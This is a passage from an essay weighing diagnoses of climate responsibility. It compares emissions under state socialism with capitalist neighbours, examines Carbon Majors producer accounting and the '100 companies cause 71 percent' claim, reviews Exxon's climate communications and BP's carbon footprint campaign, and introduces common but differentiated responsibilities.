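Even so, the International Energy Agency expected solar power to attract about 450 billion dollars of investment in 2025, more than any other part of the energy system. Several of China's biggest panel makers lost money in 2024 but kept producing enormous numbers of panels, with help from local governments that wanted the jobs. Christophers can fairly answer that state support explains much of this, and that the question is whether investment is happening fast enough. Global fossil fuel emissions still reached a record in 2025.

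If he is right about profit, public ownership is one solution, since a public company can accept a low return. Jacobin's *For a Green Transition, Decommodify Electricity* (2024) agrees with him about electricity markets and proposes a return to a "utility model", which treats the grid as shared infrastructure rather than a place for generators to compete. But Britain has a smaller solution. Since the mid-2010s, it has offered new wind and solar farms contracts that fix the price of their electricity for about 15 years. This removes most of the risk in the example above and leaves the farms in private hands.

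## State socialist economies as a test of the anti-capitalist diagnosis

In the 1980s, about a third of the world's people lived under communist governments that had abolished most private ownership of industry. Their factories and power stations had no shareholders, so their emissions offer a rough test of the claim that private profit is the root of the harm. The conclusions we can draw from this test depend on what kind of cause critics of capitalism think profit is.

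### Necessary and sufficient causes

A cause is *necessary* if the harm cannot happen without it, and *sufficient* if the harm always follows from it. If private profit is necessary for heavy pollution, economies without it should pollute much less, and even one that polluted heavily would be a serious problem for the claim. If profit is only sufficient, heavy pollution in socialist states does not refute the claim, because something else may have caused it.

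Someone who makes only the weaker claim, that profit is sufficient to keep a country burning coal, can still blame capitalists but needs a further argument that public ownership would cut emissions. If something other than profit can also keep a country burning coal, abolishing private ownership may leave that cause in place.

Many critics of capitalism hold the looser view that profit makes pollution worse but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. If they are right, socialist economies should have polluted less than otherwise similar capitalist ones. The Soviet Union is hard to match with a capitalist country. Sinyak (1991), in *USSR Energy Efficiency and Prospects*, calculates that its climate required almost twice as much heating as that of the United States or France. East Germany and Czechoslovakia make better tests because each had a capitalist neighbour with a similar climate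 and a shared history.

### Emissions before 1990

*Szenario zur Entwicklung der CO2-Emissionen in den neuen Bundesländern* (1991), a study by the German Institute for Economic Research (DIW), puts East Germany's 1989 carbon dioxide emissions at 319 million tonnes. That was about 19 tonnes per person, compared with 11.5 in West Germany. Nearly 70 percent of East Germany's energy came from lignite, a soft brown coal that emits a lot of carbon dioxide per unit of heat.

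| Country, around 1989 | Tonnes of carbon dioxide per person |
|---|---|
| United States | 22 |
| East Germany | 19 |
| Soviet Union | 13–14 |
| Czechoslovakia | 13–14 |
| West Germany | 11.5 |
| Austria | 8 |
| France | 7 |

The American, Austrian and French figures, converted from carbon to carbon dioxide, come from a minister's answer in Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament. The approximate Soviet and Czechoslovak figures come from later inventories. All three socialist countries emitted less per person than the United States but more than their Western European neighbours, which rules out profit as a necessary cause of high emissions.

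The gap is wider per unit of output. Czechoslovakia used more energy per person than Austria but produced only about a third as much. In 1985 the Soviet economy used about twice as much energy per unit of output as Western Europe's, and about 30 percent more than America's. According to FEE, an American group that campaigns for free markets, East Germany emitted more than three times as much carbon dioxide per unit of output as West Germany. This is plausible, since it would be true if East Germany produced about half as much per person as West Germany. But all these ratios are uncertain, because prices in a planned economy didn't reliably reflect what goods were worth.

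Whether the Soviet Union looks more polluting than the United States depends on the measure. Shahgedanova (1994) estimates that the Soviet Union emitted 79 percent as much air pollution as the United States in 1988 with an economy 54 percent as large, or about 1.5 times as much per unit of output. Because the Soviet Union had more people, it emitted about a third less per person. Pollution per unit of output is a good measure of waste, but climate change depends only on total emissions.

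The evidence on sulphur dioxide, which damages lungs and forests, is clearer. Hansard (1986) gives emissions of 239 kilograms per person in East Germany in 1983, against 66 in Britain and 45 in West Germany. Those were Western estimates and may have been too low. *Statistisches Jahrbuch DDR 1990* (1990), East Germany's last statistical yearbook, gives a total of 5.2 million tonnes for 1989, or about 313 kilograms per person. In 1983, West Germany ordered its large power stations to remove most of the sulphur from their smoke. By 1988, East Germany was emitting about ten times as much per square kilometre as West Germany.

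### The Aral Sea

In 1960 the Aral Sea, between Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, was the fourth-largest lake in the world. Soviet planners diverted the two rivers that fed it to irrigate cotton. By 1990 the sea had lost about 40 percent of its area and two-thirds of its water, and the remaining water was roughly three times as salty. Fishermen who had once landed over 40,000 tonnes a year had nothing left to catch, and the wind blew salt and pesticides from the dry lake bed over nearby villages.

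The shrinking of the Aral Sea, though unrelated to carbon dioxide, tests the World Socialist Movement's point that Hardin's herdsmen would have had a reason to spare the grass if they had owned the herd together. The Soviet state owned the cotton farms, the fishing fleet and the lake. Some of its planners foresaw that the lake would shrink and decided that the cotton was worth more. The state gained the cotton, while people on the shore lost their work and their health and could not vote the planners out.

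The lake went on shrinking after 1991. The newly independent countries kept growing cotton, and in Uzbekistan the government kept setting quotas for it.

### Why planned economies wasted fuel

Soviet planners set many targets in physical quantities, such as tonnes of steel or metres of cloth. In 1959 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained that Moscow's chandeliers were getting heavier because the factory earned bonuses by weight. A heavier chandelier takes more metal, and making that metal takes more coal. Sinyak describes managers under orders to fulfil the plan "by whatever means", regardless of cost.

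Energy was also too cheap. Sinyak explains that the state used one set of prices for everyday payments and another, at least twice as high, to assess new technology. The higher prices included the full cost of producing and delivering the fuel. Suppose insulating a factory costs 15,000 roubles a year and saves 1,000 tonnes of coal. If the coal costs 20 roubles a tonne to produce and deliver, the country gains 5,000 roubles a year. But if the factory pays only 10 roubles a tonne, it loses 5,000 roubles a year by insulating.

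Charging the full price might not have changed the director's mind. The Hungarian economist János Kornai said a firm has a "soft budget constraint" when it expects the state to cover its losses. Such a firm can ignore a large fuel bill or a pollution fine because neither will put it out of business, but its director could lose his bonus if it misses a production target.

People who might have objected often lacked the facts. In 1982 the East German government made environmental data secret, and the Geophysical Institute's *Bad Air Behind the Curtain* (1990) reports that the West knew almost nothing about the scale of the pollution until late 1989. Officials who had the facts often had a reason to ignore them. The Soviet ministry for water management, for example, was responsible for protecting the rivers, but it also dug the irrigation canals and judged its own success largely by how much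 it built.

All of this can happen without capitalists, but that doesn't mean public ownership causes pollution. France had the lowest emissions in the table, largely because its state-owned electricity company had built dozens of nuclear reactors. Britain's electricity company was also state-owned, but it burned mostly coal. Both companies are closer than the Soviet ministries to what Huber and other advocates of public power have in mind today, because French and British citizens could read about their power stations and vote against the government.

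### What defenders of the socialist states reply

The fullest defence of state socialism's environmental record is *Socialist States and the Environment* (2021) by the geographer Salvatore Engel-Di Mauro. According to 1804 Books' *BOOK TALK*, he argues that socialist states' record is mixed but better than that of capitalist states. In *Alternatives to Green Capitalism*, Engel-Di Mauro goes further, saying that state socialism did more environmental good than harm. He points out that humanity's cumulative carbon dioxide emissions have nearly doubled since the Soviet bloc fell.

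That figure is right, but it doesn't show what the Soviet bloc would have emitted had it survived. About a fifth of the emissions since then came from China, which is hard to count as simply capitalist. Comparing totals also favours whichever group of countries is smaller. He has a better case against the bloc's reputation for being uniquely destructive. The historian Andy Bruno, reviewing the book in *A New Environmental History of Socialist States*, dates that reputation to the late 1970s and says the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident did much to entrench it. People who know only about Chernobyl may not realise that the average American emitted more carbon dioxide than the average Soviet citizen.

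Soviet citizens emitted less partly because they consumed less. *The efficiency of energy use in the USSR* (Cooper and Schipper, 1992) found that Soviet citizens had smaller homes, fewer appliances and far fewer cars, and travelled a third as much as people in the West. This matters if the problem is overconsumption, but much of the restraint was involuntary. East Germans commonly waited more than ten years for a car, and many bought one as soon as they could after 1989. Modest living also did not make East Germany clean, because its industry and power stations wasted more than its households saved.

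Public transport and reuse were more deliberate achievements. Sinyak credits trams, metros and compact housing with keeping Soviet use of transport fuel well below that of other developed countries. East German collection points paid people for bottles, waste paper and scrap metal. These policies worked and would work elsewhere, but they affected only a small part of total emissions. According to DIW, transport produced 5 percent of East Germany's carbon dioxide, while power stations produced 40 percent.

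Another reply is that competition with the West was to blame. Engel-Di Mauro argues that socialist states had to defend themselves against capitalist powers while raising very low standards of living. The pressure was economic as well as military. When oil became expensive in the 1970s, East Germany had little foreign currency to buy it and relied even more on lignite. Thriene (1992) links this to a continuous rise in sulphur dioxide and dust from the early 1970s.

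If, as this reply holds, rivalry with the West made socialist states pollute, then states under less pressure should have polluted less, and pollution should have fallen when relations with the West improved. The little direct evidence is mixed. East Germany's armed forces and other military users emitted only 2 percent of its carbon dioxide, though that figure leaves out the factories that made their weapons. Rivalry also doesn't explain why a factory director would waste coal that his country needed. To the extent that rivalry does explain the pollution, the anti-capitalist diagnosis moves closer to the collective-action one, because rival states without private owners could drive one another to pollute.

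Some Marxists answer that the Soviet Union was never socialist. Tony Cliff argued from the late 1940s that it was "state capitalist" because workers did not control production, and the officials who did had to accumulate capital to keep up with the West, as a company must with its competitors. He developed this theory long before anyone was arguing about Soviet emissions, so he did not devise it to explain them away. If he was right, the Soviet record doesn't refute the claim that the compulsion to accumulate causes the harm.

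But no large industrial economy has ever met Cliff's standard for socialism, so his definition leaves nothing to compare capitalism with. It also weakens the case for public ownership, since a state electricity company that has to compete would be state capitalist too. The anti-capitalist diagnosis becomes unfalsifiable if its supporters decide which countries were socialist only after seeing how much they polluted. A fair test is whether they would also credit state capitalism with environmental successes such as Soviet trams and Cuban forests.

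Cuba is often the best example offered in defence of state socialism. In 2006 the conservation group WWF found that it was the only country to combine high human development with sustainable use of natural resources. It emits only about 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person, and its forests have grown since the revolution. However, Cuba's fuel use fell sharply in the early 1990s because it lost access to cheap Soviet oil, and it still burns oil for most of its electricity. Costa Rica, which has a mostly private economy, has higher life expectancy, lower emissions per person and growing forests. A state company runs most of Costa Rica's electricity supply, which supports the case for public ownership of electricity but not for a planned economy. Cuba's record shows that a socialist state can have low emissions, which both sides can accept.

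### The fall in emissions after 1990

Emissions in the former Soviet bloc fell steeply after 1990, at first mainly because the economy collapsed, though people often credit the market. DIW estimated in 1991 that East German emissions would be 224 million tonnes that year, 30 percent less than in 1989, and that output had fallen by 35 percent. East Germany was therefore emitting about 7 percent more for each unit it produced. Boehmer-Christiansen, Ufer and colleagues (1993), in *Ecological restructuring or environment friendly deindustrialization*, report that energy demand in 1991 rose by almost 10 percent in the West and fell by about 30 percent in the East. Some of the pollution may have moved west as East Germans bought Western goods instead of their own.

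Efficiency mattered more later. By 2000, according to the German environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, air quality was almost the same in the East as in the West. The agency says much of the improvement came from closing about 80 percent of the old power plants and many factories, and that owners thoroughly modernised the rest. Output had by then passed its 1989 level, so the slump no longer explained the cleaner air. The same is true of Russia, where emissions were about a third lower in 2019 than in 1990 although the economy was larger.

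Even this later improvement does not isolate the effect of private profit. East German firms gained private owners, but they also had to pay realistic prices for energy and obey West German pollution law, and the region received tens of billions of dollars a year from the West. A socialist government could in principle have raised energy prices and enforced strict pollution limits too, and the East German government had about forty years to do so.

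### China as a mixed case

In China, the Communist Party sets targets for the whole economy, and state-owned companies run most of the coal-fired power stations, the grid and the big banks. Most of the firms that make solar panels and electric cars are private and compete fiercely.

China added 78 gigawatts of new coal power in 2025, along with 315 gigawatts of solar and 119 of wind, according to The Independent's *Why China is building so many coal plants* (2026). Coal's share of electricity has nevertheless dropped from nearly 70 percent a decade ago to less than half in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Business Times' *China’s fossil fuel power tips towards annual drop on green boom* (2026). Myllyvirta's *China’s quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid* (2026) estimates that emissions fell by 3.1 percent in the third quarter and 0.5 percent over the year to date,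 continuing a flat or falling trend that began in March 2024.

As in East Germany, some of the fall comes from lost output. Construction is shrinking, so China makes less steel and cement, and the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz has made oil scarce. But clean electricity also grew by more than twice as much as total demand in the third quarter, and two-thirds of the cars sold in September were electric. Those changes are likely to outlast the slump.

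*Built for backup, contracted to run* (2026), from the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, reports that China opened 30 gigawatts of coal power in the first half of the year and retired only 2.7. The government expects coal plants to sign yearly contracts for 60 to 70 percent of the electricity they delivered the year before, an arrangement rather like a Soviet production target. China also wasted an estimated 360 terawatt-hours of wind and solar power, enough to meet all the growth in demand and let coal generation fall. Myllyvirta notes that new coal plants keep opening although existing ones run for fewer hours and earn less. A soft budget constraint may be part of the reason. Another part is that the government encouraged companies to build more coal plants after the power shortages of 2021 and 2022.

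Ownership therefore doesn't separate China's clean industries from its dirty ones. Private firms make most of the solar panels, but state companies own many of the solar farms, and the same companies often own coal plants too.

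## Who is responsible for an emission: the producer or the consumer

Burning a barrel of oil releases about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, calculates this by multiplying the energy in an average barrel (5.80 million British thermal units) by the carbon per million units (20.31 kilograms), and then by 44/12, the ratio of the weight of a carbon dioxide molecule to that of a carbon atom. This calculation does not determine whether the producer or the consumer is responsible for the emission.

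Suppose Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, pumps oil that drivers in Munich burn as fuel. Governments that report to the United Nations count emissions where they occur, so Germany reports the emissions from this fuel. Arguments about which countries owe most for past emissions usually start from these national counts. A carbon footprint assigns the same emissions to the drivers, and a count by producer assigns them to Aramco. Germany could have taxed petrol more heavily, the drivers could have taken the train, and Aramco could have left the oil in the ground, so choosing how to count emissions means choosing whom to hold responsible.

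### How Heede built Carbon Majors

Richard Heede of the Climate Accountability Institute built the best-known count of emissions by producer, now called Carbon Majors. *Tracing anthropogenic carbon dioxide and methane emissions to fossil fuel and cement producers* (2013) attributes 914 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases to 90 producers, or 63 percent of the world's carbon dioxide and methane emissions from fossil fuels and cement between 1751 and 2010. These figures exclude emissions from farming and deforestation.

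Heede chose producers whose fuel contained at least 8 million tonnes of carbon a year. They were 50 investor-owned companies, 31 state-owned companies and 9 states with a current or former planned economy. He used annual reports and company histories, going back to 1854, to find how much each had produced. He then subtracted the part that never burns, such as the 8 percent of oil that ends up in products like plastics and road surfaces, and multiplied the rest by its carbon content. He took particular care with coal, because lignite is about 33 percent carbon and anthracite about 72 percent. Finally, he added emissions from leaked methane, from the gas that producers flare at oil wells and from the fuel they use themselves. His figure for oil is about 0.37 tonnes of carbon dioxide a barrel, which is lower than the EPA's partly because he excludes the oil that never burns.

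Several companies often share an oil field, so adding up their reports can count the same barrel twice. From the 1950s to the mid-1970s, many oil companies reported the whole output of fields they only partly owned. Heede scaled those figures down, using the ratio of each company's share to the fields' full output in later years. For cement, he counted only the carbon dioxide that limestone gives off when heated, since the coal that heats the kiln is already in a coal company's total. From 1980 to 2010, his figures for oil, gas and coal are within about 3 percent of independent estimates. Greenpeace International helped fund the work, but the production figures come mostly from the companies.

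His rule for acquisitions does affect who gets the blame. It assigns an acquired company's past emissions to the buyer, so Chevron's total includes emissions from oil that Gulf and Texaco sold decades before Chevron bought them.

Heede defends counting this way by starting from the UN climate convention, which asks most of rich countries partly because they gained most from burning fossil fuels. He argues that the sellers of those fuels gained too, and that many of them are in countries such as Saudi Arabia, Iran and Mexico, where the convention asks for less. The sellers also have the money and engineers to help, and they hold the reserves that will cause future warming if burned. He concludes that they share responsibility with governments.

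### State and private producers in 2024

The London think tank InfluenceMap now maintains the database. Its *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update*, published in January 2026, links 32 companies to more than half of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement in 2024. Five years earlier, it took 38 companies to reach half. Some of this concentration comes from mergers, but about two-thirds of the 32 companies also increased their emissions in 2024.

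| Type of producer | Number | Share of world emissions | Share of emissions in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 70 | 53.4% | 67% |
| Investor-owned companies | 94 | 23.7% | 30% |
| Nation-states | 2 | 2.6% | 3% |
| Producers outside the database | – | 20.3% | – |

The last column is calculated from the one before it. A "nation-state" is a country's whole coal or cement industry, which InfluenceMap treats as one producer where it lacks figures for separate companies.

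The summary of InfluenceMap's report gives the state-owned share as 54.0 percent, but the body and conclusion give 53.4 percent. Eco-Business' *Asian state-owned companies dominate global carbon emissions* repeats the summary's figure in rounded form. State-owned companies make up 16 of the 20 largest emitters, or 17 if China's cement industry counts as one of them. The 52 percent figure in Axios' *Half of 2023's fossil-fuel carbon emissions tied to 36 companies* (2025) is for the previous year.

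How InfluenceMap sorts the producers makes a bigger difference. *The Carbon Majors Database* (2024) attributed 38 percent of the emissions it traced for 2016 to 2022 to nation-states, 37 percent to state-owned companies and 25 percent to investor-owned ones. *The Carbon Majors Database 2023 Update* then divided the coal of China, Russia, Poland and three other countries among individual companies, the largest of them state-owned. This made state-owned companies the largest group, though the ownership of the mines had not changed. Adding the two state categories together is safer, and gives 75 percent of traced emissions in the earlier count and 70 percent in 2024. State-controlled producers have accounted for more emissions than private ones since the 1950s.

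Private companies account for a larger share of historical emissions than of current ones. Chevron produced 3.1 percent of all carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement since 1750, but 1.3 percent of the 2024 total. ExxonMobil's share was 2.8 percent since 1750 and 1.6 percent in 2024. But the Soviet Union has the largest historical share, at 6.5 percent.

### The claim that 100 companies cause 71 percent of emissions

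CDP's *New report shows just 100 companies are source of over 70%* (2017), based on Heede's data, linked 100 fossil fuel producers to 71 percent of industrial greenhouse gas emissions from 1988 to 2015. The most popular version of these findings, which spread on social media, is that 100 companies cause 71 percent of all emissions.

That claim uses the wrong total, because the 71 percent is a share of a total that leaves out deforestation and methane from farms. Borst (2022) checked the claim in *No, 100 corporations do not produce 70% of total greenhouse gas emissions*, and Heede told her that the emissions his data cover make up about 70 percent of all human emissions. Seventy-one percent of 70 percent is about half. Other datasets Borst tried gave 60 to 63 percent, so the true share is uncertain but lower than 71 percent.

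The word "companies" is also misleading, because state-owned producers accounted for 59 percent of the emissions CDP traced to the 100, companies listed on stock exchanges for 32 percent and other private ones for 9 percent. One of the 100 producers was China's coal industry. Franklin (2021) reports that a British member of parliament nevertheless followed the 71 percent figure with the words "The climate crisis is a capitalist crisis." A critic of capitalism could answer that state oil companies sell on the same world market as Exxon and want the same high prices. That may be right, but the argument then depends on how markets work rather than on who owns the companies.

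The 71 percent is also less surprising than it sounds, because all 100 companies are fossil fuel producers, as Full Fact's *Are 100 companies causing 71% of carbon emissions?* (2018) points out. According to the magazine Third World Resurgence, fossil fuels caused 91 percent of industrial emissions in 2015. If the share was similar in earlier years, the 100 producers supplied a little under four-fifths of the world's fossil fuels, about what one would expect from a list of the largest suppliers.

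The Instagram post that Borst checked went further, claiming that the 100 companies would still produce 70 percent of emissions if everybody recycled and drove electric cars. But according to Heede, about 88 percent of a typical producer's total comes from customers using its products and 12 percent from its own operations. If everyone drove an electric car, oil companies would sell much less petrol and their totals would fall.

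### Demand, substitution and double counting

An oil company can accept these figures and reply that it only sold what people wanted to buy. Both the company and the driver who bought its fuel benefited, and neither could have caused the emission without the other. Counting emissions by producer therefore can't by itself show that the company is more to blame. That depends on who had alternatives, who understood the danger and who obstructed a solution.

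Consumers often have few alternatives. A commuter whose suburb has no bus needs a car, and a tenant can't replace the landlord's boiler. In 2008 a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that even a homeless American was responsible for about 8.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, mostly through a share of roads, hospitals and other public services. Heede told Borst that people like big houses and big cars, but that only a fraction of American emissions are within their immediate control. Some consumers, however, emit far more than others. The economist Lucas Chancel calculates that the highest-emitting tenth of the world's people caused nearly half of emissions in 2019, counting their investments as well as their consumption. Counting by producer hides this difference, because Aramco's total is the same whether its oil powers private jets or buses.

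Producers also argue that if they left their oil in the ground, someone else would sell the same amount. This is partly true. Suppose the world uses 100 million barrels a day and a company withdraws 1 million, which raises the price. If a 1 percent rise leads other producers to pump 0.6 percent more and consumers to burn 0.4 percent less, a rise of about 1 percent closes the gap. Rivals replace about 0.6 million barrels, and the other 0.4 million stay unburnt. In a 2018 study of Californian oil, Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus of the Stockholm Environment Institute estimated that each barrel left in the ground would lower world consumption by 0.2 to 0.6 barrels.

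People who make this objection tend to overlook that the same reasoning applies to drivers. If drivers give up 1 million barrels a day, the price falls by about 1 percent, other drivers use 0.4 million barrels more, and world consumption falls by only 0.6 million. On these figures, giving up a barrel reduces consumption somewhat more than leaving one in the ground, but neither reduces it by a full barrel. Substitution reduces what any one producer or consumer can achieve alone, which makes joint action more attractive to both.

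Even if another producer would have supplied the oil, that isn't a complete defence. A getaway driver can't excuse himself by showing that the robbers had another driver ready. Whether the same holds for a legal product that most people depend on is a moral question, which we can't answer by looking at the price of oil.

Heede took care not to assign the same barrel to two producers, but double counting occurs when someone adds different counts together. If Aramco, Germany and the drivers are each assigned all 0.43 tonnes, the total is 1.29 tonnes. This does no harm when the aim is to find everyone who could have prevented an emission, but it matters a great deal when dividing the cost of the damage. If Germany had already taxed the drivers for the damage, a court that also made Aramco pay for it would charge twice for the same tonnes. Dividing the cost requires a separate rule, because none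 of the counts provides one.

### From a company's emissions to heat damage

Two papers in *Nature* have used Carbon Majors to link particular producers to harm. In *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin (2025) first ran a simple climate model with all emissions, then without those of one company, and took the difference as the warming that company had caused. For Chevron this is a few hundredths of a degree. (As a rough check, the IPCC's ratio of 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide gives about 0.026°C for Chevron's 57 billion tonnes.) Next they estimated how much hotter this warming had made the hottest days of the year in each region. Finally they used the past relationship between extreme heat and economic growth to estimate the lost income.

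"Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability" concludes that the world economy would be $28 trillion larger without the extreme heat caused by emissions from 111 fossil fuel producers between 1991 and 2020. Chevron's share of the losses was very likely between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion. The losses fell most heavily on tropical regions that had emitted little.

The last step is the least certain, as the width of Chevron's range suggests. The total also leaves out floods and rising seas, which would make it larger, and the benefits people got from the fuel, which would offset some of it. Removing Chevron from the model also assumes that nobody else would have sold the oil. If only 0.4 of each barrel would have stayed in the ground, as in the example above, Chevron's range falls to between about $320 billion and $1.4 trillion. Plaintiffs who use these figures will argue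 that courts should ignore the hypothetical replacement, as they would for the getaway driver.

*Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (Quilcaille et al., 2025) examined 213 heatwaves from an international disaster database, all recorded between 2000 and 2023. Warming made the typical heatwave of 2000 to 2009 about 20 times more likely, and the typical heatwave of 2010 to 2019 about 200 times more likely. About a quarter of the 213 heatwaves would have been virtually impossible in the late nineteenth-century climate. Emissions from 180 producers caused about half of the increase in the heatwaves' intensity.

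The researchers then counted how many of these heatwaves a single producer's emissions were enough to make possible. The count ranged from 16 to 53, depending on the producer, and was above 50 for each of the 14 largest. Adding the counts together would count many heatwaves more than once, because those of the 14 largest producers cover mostly the same ones. The counts also don't measure how much each producer contributed. A small Russian coal company's emissions were enough to make 16 heatwaves possible, because a heatwave just beyond the limit of the old climate needs only slight extra warming to occur. The shares of intensity are more informative for comparing producers.

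### What Exxon knew and what it told the public

In 2015 journalists published internal documents showing that Exxon's scientists had studied global warming since the late 1970s. The company told the public to read the documents and make up their own minds. In response, Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes, then both at Harvard, read 187 documents for *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, published in 2017, and recorded whether each acknowledged that warming was real and caused by people. They found this acknowledgment in 83 percent of the company's peer-reviewed papers and 80 percent of its internal documents, but in only 12 percent of its paid editorials in the *New York Times*, 81 percent of which expressed doubt.

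ExxonMobil objected that many of the advertisements came from Mobil, a separate company until the two merged in 1999. The objection has some force, since it was Mobil that told readers in 1997 that climate science was too uncertain to justify a plan that might throw economies into turmoil. Supran and Oreskes then sorted the documents by company and concluded that Exxon, Mobil and the merged company had each misled the public. Two examples are hard to blame on Mobil. Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, said in Beijing in 1997 that waiting twenty years to act would make little difference to temperatures in the middle of the 21st century. In 2000, after the merger, ExxonMobil ran an advertisement titled "Unsettled Science".

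ExxonMobil's language later changed. Supran and Oreskes's *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (2021) uses software to compare the words in 180 documents. In internal documents and scientific papers, the company connected warming with burning fossil fuels. In advertisements, it wrote about "risk" and consumers' demand for energy, which made warming seem to come from what customers wanted rather than what the company sold. The contrast with the company's own technical documents makes this pattern suspicious, although an oil company could write about demand simply because demand is its business.

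In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) checked the forecasts that Exxon's scientists had reported between 1977 and 2003. Between 63 and 83 percent proved accurate, depending on the method of comparison. On average, the forecasts projected warming of 0.20°C per decade, about the same as those of university and government scientists at the time. When Exxon publicly questioned climate models, it was therefore questioning forecasts that its own scientists were also making.

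ExxonMobil replied that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions, and quoted a New York judge who had ruled in its favour in 2019 and praised the company's staff. That case concerned what ExxonMobil told investors about the future cost of climate regulation, and the judge wrote that he was not absolving the company of responsibility for contributing to climate change.

Exxon's scientists published many of their results and took some of their forecasts from outside researchers, so the accuracy of those forecasts doesn't show that the company had secret knowledge. Governments had similar information. Heede notes that a US presidential panel warned about carbon dioxide in 1965 and the National Research Council did so in 1979. The documents do show that Exxon publicly cast doubt on conclusions it accepted internally.

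### The ecological footprint and BP

The idea of a personal footprint began as criticism of growth. In 1992 the ecologist William Rees, of the University of British Columbia, proposed measuring a city's *ecological footprint*, the area of productive land and water needed to supply what its people consume and to absorb their waste. He developed the method with his student Mathis Wackernagel, and they published a book on it in 1996. They wanted to show that rich cities depend on far more land than they occupy. They counted carbon dioxide emissions as the area of forest that would be needed to absorb them.

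BP helped to turn this into a question for individuals. In 2000 the company adopted the slogan "Beyond Petroleum", and in the middle of the decade its advertisements asked people about their carbon footprints and sent them to an online calculator. BP didn't invent the phrase "carbon footprint", but it spent heavily on making it familiar. Some of the advertisements also described BP's own efforts to cut emissions, so the campaign didn't blame only customers. But the calculator left out the company's own total under the producer count. In 2024 that total was 354 million tonnes, about as much as 80 million average American cars emit in a year.

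A family can still use a carbon footprint to see that one long flight does more damage than years of plastic straws. But the footprint is an incomplete account of responsibility, because voting for a carbon tax doesn't shrink a voter's footprint until the tax passes.

### Whether small remedies weaken support for large ones

If thinking about personal habits makes people less willing to support laws, campaigns like BP's could do harm even when every fact in them is true. *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein, 2019) tested a related effect in six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking. Some participants considered a carbon tax alone, while others could also choose a nudge that would supply households with renewable electricity unless they opted out. The tax got less support when the nudge was available, although participants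 could choose both. The effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the nudge would achieve.

Other experiments tested the effect of personal behaviour more directly. In a survey in Japan, Seth Werfel (2017) asked some people to list what they had done to save energy. They then supported a carbon tax increase less than people who had not made a list. Risa Palm and colleagues (2020) showed nearly 2,000 Americans various messages about climate change. Messages that recommended changes in behaviour made people less willing to change their own, and less willing to support candidates who favoured climate action. Messages about policy did not have this effect.

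But Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber concluded in 2021 that focusing on personal behaviour rarely weakens support for climate policy and sometimes strengthens it. Someone who has bought an electric car may start to see themselves as a person who cares about the climate, and vote accordingly. These results are compatible if small remedies weaken support mainly when people believe the remedies are enough. That would explain why telling people how little the nudge achieved restored support for the tax.

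The experiments record what people say within minutes of reading a message, so they do not measure the effect of BP's campaign, which ran for years alongside many other influences. Nick Chater and Loewenstein (2022) have since argued that companies promote individual remedies to head off regulation, and that behavioural scientists, themselves included, unintentionally helped them. That motive is plausible, but the size of the effect on climate laws is unknown. The opposite error, blaming only producers, may also be harmful, because a person who believes that 100 companies cause 71 percent of emissions whatever anyone else does has little reason to insulate a house or accept a higher tax on petrol.

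### What deception can prove

Exxon's record is good evidence for the distributive diagnosis, because a company that was only free-riding would have had no reason to pay for advertisements casting doubt on the science. The record does not show how much faster governments would have acted if the company had told the truth. Finding that out would require comparing countries where the industry advertised heavily with similar countries where it did not, and even then the free-rider problem between countries would remain.

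Deception is weaker evidence that capitalism is the root cause. Shareholders gave Exxon a strong motive to mislead, but state producers also have oil fields to protect, and governments can hide information without paying for advertisements, as East Germany did with its environmental data. InfluenceMap grades companies' lobbying on climate policy from A+ to F. None of the seven large state-owned companies it graded got better than a C−, and five got a D or worse. The nine private companies did slightly better, with five getting a D or worse, but they lobbied more actively. InfluenceMap campaigns for corporate accountability, so its grades involve some judgement, but they give no sign that public ownership makes an oil company support climate laws.

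A supporter of the anti-capitalist diagnosis could reply that the profit motive makes deception normal for private companies, as tobacco companies showed when they denied that smoking caused cancer. But Heede points out that regulation, lawsuits and shareholder pressure did much to control tobacco while the companies stayed in private hands.

For state producers, those tools are often unavailable, because the state that owns the oil also writes the laws and votes at the United Nations. In November 2025, more than 80 countries at the COP in Brazil supported a plan to move away from fossil fuels, but producers including Saudi Arabia and Russia blocked it. According to Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies*, countries that opposed the plan controlled 17 of the 20 largest emitters.

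## Common but differentiated responsibilities between North and South

Saudi Arabia and Russia resist demands to give up fossil fuels because they have oil to protect, but many poorer countries with little or no oil also resist such demands. These poorer countries argue that the rich countries of the global North have already used most of the atmosphere's room for carbon dioxide, and have neither cut their own emissions fast enough nor paid others to do without coal. They thus offer another diagnosis of the deadlock, in which rich countries are responsible and should cut their emissions first and pay poorer countries to follow.

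### Contribution and capacity

Governments accepted part of this argument in 1992. Under Article 3 of the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, all states are to protect the climate, but some are to do more than others, according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Developed countries are to take the lead.

The phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities" combines two grounds for asking more of a country. The first is its contribution to the problem. The preamble to the UNFCCC notes that most past and current emissions came from developed countries. The second is its capacity to act, which depends on money, technology and skilled people. In 1992 mostly the same countries ranked highest on both, so negotiators could sign without choosing between the two grounds.

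Whether a rich country that industrialized late should do more than a poor one that industrialized early depends on whether responsibility is based on past emissions or capacity to act. South Korea was very poor in the 1950s and is now about as rich per person as Japan. Ukraine has burned coal from the Donbas since the nineteenth century and has emitted roughly one and a half times as much carbon dioxide as South Korea, with a smaller population and a fraction of the income. Ukraine should therefore do more than South Korea based on past emissions, but less based on capacity.

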